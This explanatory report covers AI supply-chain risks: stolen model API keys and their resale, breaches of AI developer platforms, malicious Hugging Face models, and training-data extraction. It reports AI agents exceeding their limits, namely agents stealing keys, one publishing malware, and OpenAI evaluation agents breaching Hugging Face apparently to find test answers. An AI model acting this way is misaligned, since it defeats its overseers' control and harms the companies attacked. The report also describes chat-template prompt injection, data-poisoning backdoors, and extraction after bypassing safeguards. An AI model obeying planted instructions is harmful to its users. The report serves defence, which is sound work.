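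Resold access to paid models costs far less than the official price. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that sold access at 40 to 60 per cent off. Another service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google's analysts infer from the gap that Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). A low price alone is weak evidence of theft. Okta's *free tokens for sale* describes a reseller that charges 5 to 15 per cent of the official price and says its supply comes from the free credits that cloud companies give to new accounts. The case against Jet Night is stronger because Google also traced a thief who was supplying it with keys.

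Many buyers are ordinary developers who want a discount or live where the model's maker does not sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 research papers. A reseller can read every prompt, so an employee who uses one to save money may leak company data. The reseller may also quietly substitute a cheaper model.

Some thieves use the stolen keys themselves. Amazon found AI agents that spent about a month stealing model keys from exposed applications and using them to pay for further searches, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

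### Comparison with cryptocurrency mining

LLMjacking resembles cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The processing power of the hijacked computers limits how much a cryptojacker can earn. Someone reselling access through a stolen model key isn't limited by the victim's machines, because the provider answers the requests on its own hardware and can serve hundreds of the reseller's customers at once.

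Many providers set no limit on use and charge for it at the end of a billing cycle, according to Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks. A victim may therefore not learn of the theft until the invoice arrives, and the loss grows in the meantime. Criminals can also run up large bills by renting cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency, but they have to start and set up those machines first.

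### The intrusions of autumn 2026

Platforms where developers build and host AI applications store keys for many customers. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine such platforms that disclosed security incidents in October, including Fireworks, Railway and OpenCode. Wiz, where Read and McCarthy work, raised the count to at least 14 by early November, according to *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (Infobae, 2026).

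The public reports describe intruders searching for environment variables, especially those holding AI keys. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials, Railway suspected a weakness in its build system, and Warp pointed to a supplier. Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to attribute all the intrusions to one group. Three of the companies saw signs of a "swarm" of AI agents, but unrelated attackers can use similar tools. Some of the increase may also reflect closer attention. For example, Northflank acted after an alert from Wiz.

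The damage varied as well. OpenCode said the breach may have exposed the AI keys of 1.4 per cent of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Northflank told customers to treat every environment variable as stolen. Zeabur said it would close because of its breach.

### Two stolen keys

Wiz traced two companies' keys that thieves had taken through one of these platforms. The first unauthorised request with each key came within 30 minutes of the theft, from a home internet address, during a one-minute sweep that tested several organisations' keys. For the next few days, what appears to have been a single program checked both keys, making 14 to 120 calls a day.

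On the fourth day, someone looked up the first account's quotas and 22 seconds later began using the key in bulk. Over 30 hours the thief made about 800,000 calls to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, of which about 90 per cent succeeded. The key's permissions let the thief spread requests across Amazon's regions, so Amazon's rate limits rejected only about 6 per cent of them.

The second key had some restrictions. Seven days after the theft, it reappeared in what looked like a reseller's pool, where a single address used it to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of which succeeded. Wiz estimated that the two cases together cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

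The first thief averaged about 7 calls a second and the second about 36. Wiz gave no separate cost for the first key, so suppose that its 720,000 successful calls cost $50,000, or about 7 cents each. Three controls would have changed that loss as follows:

| Control | Thief's successful calls | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720,000 | $50,000 |
| Limit of one request a second | At most 108,000 | $7,500 |
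| Hard spending cap with $2,500 remaining | 36,000 | $2,500 |
| Alert on the first unfamiliar address, key revoked within a day | At most about 120 | Under $10 |

A request limit suits a company with light, steady traffic. A company that needs 20 requests a second cannot set the limit at one, and under any limit the thief's requests count towards the same limit as the owner's. The spending cap would have stopped the thief after about 90 minutes, but it would also have stopped the company's own application. A cap works this quickly only if the provider counts spending as it happens. If the figures had arrived six hours late, the thief could have spent another $10,000.

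The alert would have saved the most because requests made with the keys normally came from the platform's machines, so one from a home IP address would have stood out. Someone would still have had to read the alert and revoke the key. Owners cannot count on having four days to do this. Unit 42 has seen thieves connect exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes.

### Larger bills and how often they occur

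*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes bills of up to $1 million, reported by Google and its incident-response arm, Mandiant. Some victims' charges passed $100,000 in a day. The thief supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing nearly $1 million. That is almost $2 a call, compared with roughly 6 cents per successful call in Wiz's two cases. Longer prompts or more expensive models could explain the difference. Because the cost per call can vary this much, a limit on requests cannot replace a limit on spending.

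A thief with broad permissions can also get around limits. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruder turned on AI services that the victim had switched off. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes another intruder who kept creating and deleting service accounts to escape rate limits. Limits therefore need to cover the whole account, and a program's credential should not have permission to create keys or change billing settings.

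CrowdStrike, another security company, described a case from May 2026 that began with a long-lived access key. The intruder could not use the models at first, but obtained temporary credentials and wider permissions. Shivam reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that the intruder then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before an automatic request limit (throttling) slowed them. CrowdStrike did not report the final bill.

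Google, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta and Sysdig all sell defences against this kind of theft. The cases they report may be accurate, but nobody can use them to calculate the share of companies affected or a typical loss, because incident responders mostly see companies that noticed a problem and paid for help. The sample leaves out a firm that lost $300 and replaced its key, as well as one that never noticed the theft.

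Amazon's decoy servers recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). This is good evidence that attackers are trying more often, but one automated program can make thousands of attempts, and attacks on decoys have no real victims.

### Braintrust and other stores of keys

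Braintrust helps companies test and monitor their AI applications. To run those tests it needs access to models, so customers store their providers' API keys with it. On 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, Braintrust discovered that intruders had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts and had probably gained access to those keys.

Braintrust told customers the next day and advised all of them to replace their keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that Braintrust had confirmed one affected customer, while three others had noticed suspicious spikes in use. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool "becomes a credential warehouse". Breaking into one can give an attacker more than attacking its customers separately, since a single intrusion may yield keys to dozens of accounts.

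A customer can limit the damage by giving each tool its own key, with a low spending cap and access only to the models it tests. If the tool leaks the key, the customer can revoke it without interrupting anything else.

Unit 42 recommends a central gateway that keeps providers' keys off developers' machines, and its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells one. A gateway makes usage easier to monitor, but it holds every key, which is also LiteLLM's weakness. In one of Google's cases, an attacker exploited a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

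### Revoking, replacing and restricting keys

Vercel warned its customers that deleting a stored copy of a key does not disable it. The issuer accepts the key until its owner revokes it. Other copies may survive in old versions of the code or in web archives. SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data* reports that researchers found roughly 12,000 working keys and passwords in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

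Key rotation means replacing a key and revoking the old one. In a routine rotation, the owner creates the new key, installs it and checks that the application works before revoking the old key. After a theft, it is usually better to revoke the stolen key first and accept a short outage. The owner should also look for keys and accounts the thief has created, since one of Google's intruders disguised a backdoor account as a billing tool.

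Scheduled rotation helps less than its popularity suggests. A key replaced every 90 days has, on average, 45 days left when a thief takes it, and the thieves Wiz described needed only four and seven days to begin bulk use. A token that expired after an hour might have worked when they first tested it, but it would have expired before bulk use began. Short-lived tokens don't help if the thief also takes a secret that can obtain new ones, such as an OAuth refresh token.

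If the provider had accepted each key only from the platform's network addresses, it would have blocked the home computer that first tested Wiz's two keys. This restriction is harder to apply when a platform's addresses change often or many customers share them. It also may not stop an intruder who is already inside the supplier's systems, as in Uber's case.

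## Downloaded models as dependencies: Hugging Face

A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines doesn't have to pay a model host or hold keys that a thief could resell, but it depends on whoever published the files. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, has more than 3 million models and is used by more than 200,000 companies, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Nvidia, which Huang runs, agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion.

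Each model on the hub has a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. It contains the weights, configuration files and sometimes Python code. A downloaded model can harm its user in three ways. The files may run hostile code on the user's machine, someone may have trained the weights to misbehave in particular circumstances, or the model's name may now belong to a different publisher.

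### Files that run code

Many Python programs save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is in effect a short program for rebuilding the saved object. Some of its instructions call Python functions named in the file, because a plain list of values isn't enough to rebuild every kind of object. An ordinary model file calls functions that create arrays of numbers, but a malicious one can call the function that runs operating-system commands. Those commands run while Python is loading the file, before anyone has sent the model a prompt, and the model may work normally afterwards.

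Safetensors, a newer format, leaves out the instructions. Its header lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the numbers follow. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. Hive Security, a security blog, recommends the format for this reason and advises extra scrutiny of any model that doesn't offer it. For older files, PyTorch has a "weights-only" setting that limits a pickle to the functions needed to rebuild weights.

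A scanner can list the functions that a pickle file would call, without running the file, and flag any that a model should not need. A scanner that checks against a list of known dangerous functions will miss any that are not on the list. Allowing only functions on an approved list is safer, but will sometimes reject a harmless model.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models also need custom Python code from their repository, which Hugging Face's libraries are meant to block unless the developer turns on trust_remote_code. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three ways around that block in Diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library downloaded a repository in two requests but checked for custom code only at the first. In one of the attacks, someone changed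 the repository's configuration between the two requests, so the library ran unchecked code. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 in early May 2026.

Other attackers hope that developers will turn the option on. On 24 November 2026 an AI agent published a fake Llama model whose configuration pointed to Python code that stole credentials. The agent tested the model on its own machine 14 seconds later and leaked its own API key and database password, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security firm JFrog. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

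### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that packs weights and settings into one file. Loading a GGUF file does not run Python code from it. But the file includes a chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. A hostile template can add text that the user never sees.

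Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. One account, Mir2k, had published two models that contained a Windows remote-control program, hidden after the end of the weights in a part of the file that loading software does not read. On the day of the scan, the account rewrote both models' templates so that every answer would begin with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

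黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that the other account, timdedid, published three models for coding. These files contained no hidden program, but when a user's message included a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This is prompt injection in which the hostile text comes from the model's own file rather than a web page or an email.

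Mir2k had also tried to evade scanners. One of its files ended with about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have found nothing. In the other, compression removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, calculates where the weights should end and reports anything after that point. A safetensors file could not have hidden the program this way, because the loader rejects files with extra bytes. A safetensors model could still have come with a hostile template, which would be in a separate file. Templates are readable text, and a user can compare a model's template with the original developer's version.

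The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them two days later. Düzgün calls these downloads "victims" in the article's title but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is probably much lower, because a Mir2k user had to run the command, and a timdedid user needed both an agent with permission to run programs and the right phrase. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November and never updated it had the malware on disk but no template prompting them to start it.

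Five models in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 650,000, but the count covers only GGUF files. It leaves out hostile pickle files, custom Python code, weights with hidden behaviour, and hub pages that contain no model. JFrog found at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which normally host demonstrations, leading visitors to malware disguised as tools for the game Roblox, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Attackers who want passwords evidently find it easier to make a fake download page than a malicious model.

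Loading an unfamiliar model in an isolated environment with no credentials or internet access covers more cases than any other precaution. Code in a pickle file or a repository could still run there, but there would be little data to steal and no way to send it out. Isolation would not protect someone who copied Mir2k's command into a terminal on their own laptop.

### Weights trained to misbehave

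A backdoor in a model is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Whoever trains the model can insert one. An outsider may also be able to insert one by data poisoning, which means placing documents where a developer will collect them as training data.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would take about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and larger models would need more. In October 2025 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of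 four sizes from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A perplexity increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

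The increase passed 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100. The table shows how small a share of the training data those 250 documents made up, at the standard amount of training for each model size.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
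| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. A developer therefore cannot rely on the size of its dataset for protection. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but getting a developer to collect them and not filter them out is harder.

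Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They tested a more dangerous behaviour by fine-tuning existing models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so a dishonest worker at a supplier like Mercor might be able to add such examples. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less than the public web.

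Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of the further training that developers give a model before release, partly to make it safe. When they trained another model to switch from English to German on a trigger, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They also did not test complex behaviour, such as an agent stealing files only in a certain company's network. Teaching a model such behaviour may take more poisoned examples.

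For a company that downloads a model, the figure of 250 matters mainly if the publisher is honest and an outsider has poisoned the training data. A dishonest publisher controls the whole training process and can use as many poisoned examples as the backdoor requires.

### What tests for backdoors can find

Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors because a backdoored model behaves normally on almost every prompt. A trigger made of three words from a vocabulary of 20,000 could be any of 8 trillion sequences. Testing phrases close to the trigger may not reveal the backdoor either. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their triggers, the models mostly behaved normally. Their fine-tuned models also did about as well on standard benchmarks as models without poisoned data, so a buyer comparing scores would not have noticed the backdoor.

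More specialised methods search for inputs that produce a suspicious change in behaviour, or look for unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations. They are more likely to succeed when the tester knows what the bad behaviour would look like or has a clean version of the same model for comparison. Someone who downloads a stranger's model usually has neither advantage. In 2025, Souly and colleagues listed backdoor detection and training-data filtering among the problems that needed more research. A test can show that a model has a backdoor, but a clean result is weak evidence that it has none.

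Further training on clean data might remove a backdoor, but the owner can't confirm that it worked without knowing the trigger. Choosing a publisher with a reputation to lose is easier and probably helps more, so it's important to know who published the files.

### Names that change hands

Developers usually request a model from Hugging Face by the publisher's account name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that these names are not enough to identify the publisher. When an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model's name. Programs that still requested the original model could then download the replacement.

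Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 illustrate the problem with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that request the model fail, and their owners have a reason to investigate. Suppose instead that another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so the programs keep working and nobody updates the name in their code. If an attacker then registers "DentalAI", the redirection stops and the same programs fetch the attacker's model without interruption.

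Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers run models from a catalogue. Both catalogues listed Hugging Face models whose publishers no longer existed. For each test, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments in which the models ran. Google's was a container with limited access to anything else, while Microsoft's gave them a foothold in the customer's Azure environment with whatever permissions the model's service had. They removed the code afterwards.

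A customer of either service could have run the attacker's model without visiting Hugging Face. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

The simplest protection is to pin the model to a commit, a particular saved version of the repository. The commit's identifier is a hash of the contents and history, so an attacker who registers the name cannot reproduce that identifier with different files, and a request for the pinned commit fails. Pinning would also have kept Mir2k's users on the version they first downloaded, with the old template. Somebody has to keep the pinned version up to date, as with a lock file.

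Saraf and Balassiano recommend that companies also keep their own scanned copy of any model used in a sensitive system. This takes storage, but it lets the company keep working if the publisher deletes its account. They suggest searching for model names in parts of the code that people rarely check, such as default settings and comments.

### The July 2026 intrusion

An attacker who controlled the hub itself would not need to take over a publisher's name. In July 2026, an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation were responsible.

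Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It had also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and advised users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution. An intruder with a publisher's token could upload an altered version of a model.

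Hugging Face discovered the intrusion when its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several alerts. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked many of the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's models. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log away from an outside model host, so in this case using a downloadable model reduced the company's exposure.

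On 27 July Hugging Face published a more detailed account, which dated the activity to 9–13 July. The intruder had opened only five customer datasets, whose names suggested a link to cybersecurity challenges and solutions. According to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer records the intruder read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face also stated more firmly than before that the intrusion had affected no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

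The intruder was apparently looking for the answers to a test and had no obvious reason to alter anyone's model, so the clean result does not show how well the hub would withstand an attacker who wanted to tamper with models. Outsiders also have to rely largely on Hugging Face's own investigation, unless they recorded the hashes of a model's files before 9 July and could compare them with the files on the hub afterwards. Few users keep such records, but publishers can make a similar check possible for all users by signing their models.

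### How model signing works

A hash on a model's download page offers little protection against an intruder who can change both the page and the model. A signature is created with a private key, which the publisher keeps secret and stores somewhere else. The matching public key can only check signatures.

To sign a model, the publisher calculates a hash of every file, lists the hashes, and uses a private key to sign a hash of the list. A user who downloads the model recalculates the hashes and uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has changed even one weight since the model was signed, the hashes differ and the check fails.

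A small example with RSA shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model is one file containing the weights 4, 9, 2 and 5. A simple hash multiplies each weight by its position, adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The sum is 4 + 18 + 6 + 20 = 48, so the hash is 15.

The publisher's private key is 7 and the public key is 3, both used with the number 33. To sign the file, the publisher raises its hash, 15, to the power of the private key. The result, 15⁷ = 170,859,375, leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 33, so the signature is 27. To check the signature, the user raises it to the power of the public key. The result, 27³ = 19,683, leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 33. This matches the user's own hash of the file, so the signature is valid.

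Suppose an intruder changes the third weight from 2 to 3. The sum becomes 51 and the hash 18, but the signature still gives 15, so the user rejects the file. The intruder would need a signature that gives 18, and calculating one requires the private key. Anyone could work out the key in this example because the numbers are tiny, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. Real hashes are also designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash.

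The method depends on getting the right public key. If users take it from the same page as the model, an intruder can replace the model, the signature and the key together. A company could get the key from the publisher's own website, or use a certificate from a trusted organisation confirming whose key it is. It could then record the key with the model in its bill of materials. A person who later registered the abandoned name "DentalAI" could not sign with DentalAI's old key, but this protects only users whose software refuses unsigned models. The signature should also cover every file in the repository, since a malicious template can do harm even if the weights are unchanged.

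A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these files and that nobody has altered them since. It does not show whether the model was trained honestly. Mir2k could have signed its own models, and a reputable developer whose training data contained 250 poisoned documents would sign the resulting model in good faith. A signature also does not show that the people behind a release had permission to publish it. When attackers compromised LiteLLM for the second time, in October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed their malicious version.

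### How much attention backdoored weights deserve

Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera, said in an interview with Zorz (2026), *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, that attacks through model weights are still rare. According to Lee, most supply-chain incidents affect developers' ordinary tools and public package registries, while manipulated weights appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations, though a single real campaign could change this overnight. Zentera sells products that isolate parts of a network, so Lee has an interest in recommending isolation over tools for inspecting AI. However, the malicious uploads of November 2026 support the claim about weights, since the attackers used Python code, chat templates and hidden programs, and neither Düzgün nor JFrog reported a model with backdoored weights.

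The usual reply is that nobody would notice a good attack of this kind. In a report covered by *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), the security firm Eclypsium gives the example of a small change that could make a model more likely to choose an unsafe software package or write code that checks security certificates badly. Eclypsium was concerned with attackers who tamper with the machine running the model, but a dishonest publisher could try to train the same behaviour into the weights. A developer who found the faulty code would probably take it for one of the mistakes that models ordinarily make.

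The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none. LiteLLM's malware crashed a machine, and Mir2k's left millions of extra bytes in a file, but a backdoor in the weights might leave no comparable trace. It is still reasonable to think Lee is right about most criminals, who want credentials or money quickly and have easier ways to get them. A backdoor takes skill, and its author may wait months for the right company to use the model and for the trigger to appear, so it would suit an intelligence service better than a gang that steals passwords.

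A company with limited time should therefore deal with file formats, custom code and pinned versions first, because these measures take little effort and address attacks that have already happened. For the weights, it makes more sense to limit what the model can do than to search extensively for a backdoor trigger. People who review and test the code a model writes before using it may catch a bad certificate check, whether it comes from a backdoor or a mistake. If an agent can run commands without approval, nobody can check them first, so its user should be much more particular about where the model came from.

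## Training data recovered from models

A company that has carefully checked a downloaded model can still cause a leak by fine-tuning it on private records. Anyone who can prompt the model may then be able to recover parts of those records.

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. When a prediction is poor, the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Most adjustments teach the model patterns that many documents share, such as grammar or the usual layout of an invoice. A customer's phone number follows no such pattern, so the model can get better at predicting it only by storing it. The weights do not contain the number as readable text, so searching the file would not find it, but the model may still produce it when given the right opening words.

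Deleting the original invoice does not change the weights. Restricting access to its folder has no effect either, because the model does not open the folder when it answers. The only sure way to remove the number is to repeat the training without the invoice.

Researchers disagree about whether a model that has memorised text contains a copy of it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that any text a model has memorised must be somewhere in its weights. Google's researchers write in *VaultGemma* (2025) that they do not mean to imply that a model contains a copy of its training data. The distinction matters in copyright cases, but when a chatbot reveals a customer's phone number, the customer is equally exposed under either view.

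### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights encode the text closely enough to make it unusually probable as output. Extraction means getting the model to output that text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed extraction does not show that the model has memorised nothing, because a different prompt might have worked.

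Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. It can do harm without revealing any text. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of cancer patients, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was among them also learns the diagnosis.

Membership inference, which means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data, is difficult against large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test one of the strongest known attacks. They measured how often the attack ranked a random training example above a random example from outside the data, so guessing would score 0.5. Against models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the attack scored below 0.7.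 But its score against one small model rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model made two passes over half as much text. Fine-tuning often involves many passes, so a company training on its own records can take little reassurance from the low scores.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Until 2020 many researchers assumed that a model trained on a huge dataset would not memorise individual documents. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages to which the model gave unusually high probability, and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. More than 600 were exact copies. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the memorised text appeared in only one training document.

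All of this text was already on the public web, which is why the researchers chose GPT-2. The one-in-three rate applies to passages the researchers had selected as most likely to be copied, not to GPT-2's output in ordinary use.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that training ChatGPT to behave like an assistant had hidden memorised text without removing it. In an ordinary test, only 0.02 per cent of ChatGPT's output belonged to long passages copied from the web, so it at first looked much safer than other models. The researchers then found a prompt that made it abandon its conversational style, and they recovered more than 10,000 different training passages for $200. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9 per cent contained some that the model had memorised.

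The prompt did not work on the other commercial models the researchers tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. To confirm that a passage was real, they searched for it in nine terabytes of public web text, so they would have missed any text ChatGPT produced from a private source.

### Books as a test of memorisation

Books are convenient for such experiments because researchers can compare the output with a known text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. These probabilities are normally tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90 per cent probability would produce all 50 only about 0.5 per cent of the time, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. The researchers therefore counted any passage with a probability of at least 0.1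 per cent as memorised.

Most models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from the whole collection, but it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. When prompted with the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it generated almost the entire book. A low average rate therefore does not rule out a complete leak of one document.

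Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only the opening of each book. Two of the models complied at once, while the other two did so only after the researchers had got around their safeguards. For the first Harry Potter book, the results were:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Cost of continuing the text | Safeguards bypassed first |
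|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than that chapter. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training had ended, and none of the models could continue it.

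Experiments with famous novels are a poor guide to business data, because fans and reviewers quote Harry Potter all over the web, whereas a supplier's contract may appear in the training data once. The experiments show that a model can store a very long document, but they don't measure how often this happens with private documents.

### False positives

A model can also produce the right words without having memorised them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it correctly completed 7.54 per cent of the passages from its training data and 1.84 per cent of similar passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore prediction.

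The same problem affects a widely discussed claim that fine-tuned models can reproduce 85 to 90 per cent of some books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that the researchers who made this claim counted matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is about 37. They also gave the models detailed summaries of the passages, which could leak some of the wording, and combined the results of 100 attempts at each passage. Cooper accepts that they recovered some long passages and that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier. A company that fine-tunes a model may therefore expose someone else's data as well as its own.

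Testing a model for leaked customer records requires a similar control. The company can withhold some records from training and check whether the model completes them about as often as those it was trained on.

### What makes memorisation more likely

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models trained on a large public dataset reproduced more of it when the model was larger, the passage appeared more often in the data, or the prompt was longer. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test passages. The largest model completed 33 per cent of passages when prompted with 50 tokens of the original and 65 per cent when prompted with 450. The researchers deliberately included many repeated passages in the test, so these percentages are much higher than for typical training text.

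The link between how often information appears in training data and how often it can be extracted is less clear when a company fine-tunes a model on private records. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used 26,306 discharge reports from a German hospital to train models to write follow-up plans. The reports contained people's names, which the plans did not need. How often a name appeared in the reports explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it.

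The measured leak was fairly small. Given the 50 tokens before each name and the name's first letter, a one-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, but these covered only 15 different names in each case. Without the first letter, it got one name right before fine-tuning and one afterwards. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the number of correct names fell after fine-tuning. These results suggest that a thief without part of the original report would have recovered little, though a more determined attack might have done better.

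Rare facts are at greater risk. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,000 examples based on invented job applications. In 20 of the examples (1 per cent), the correct answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. The model memorised these numbers almost perfectly.

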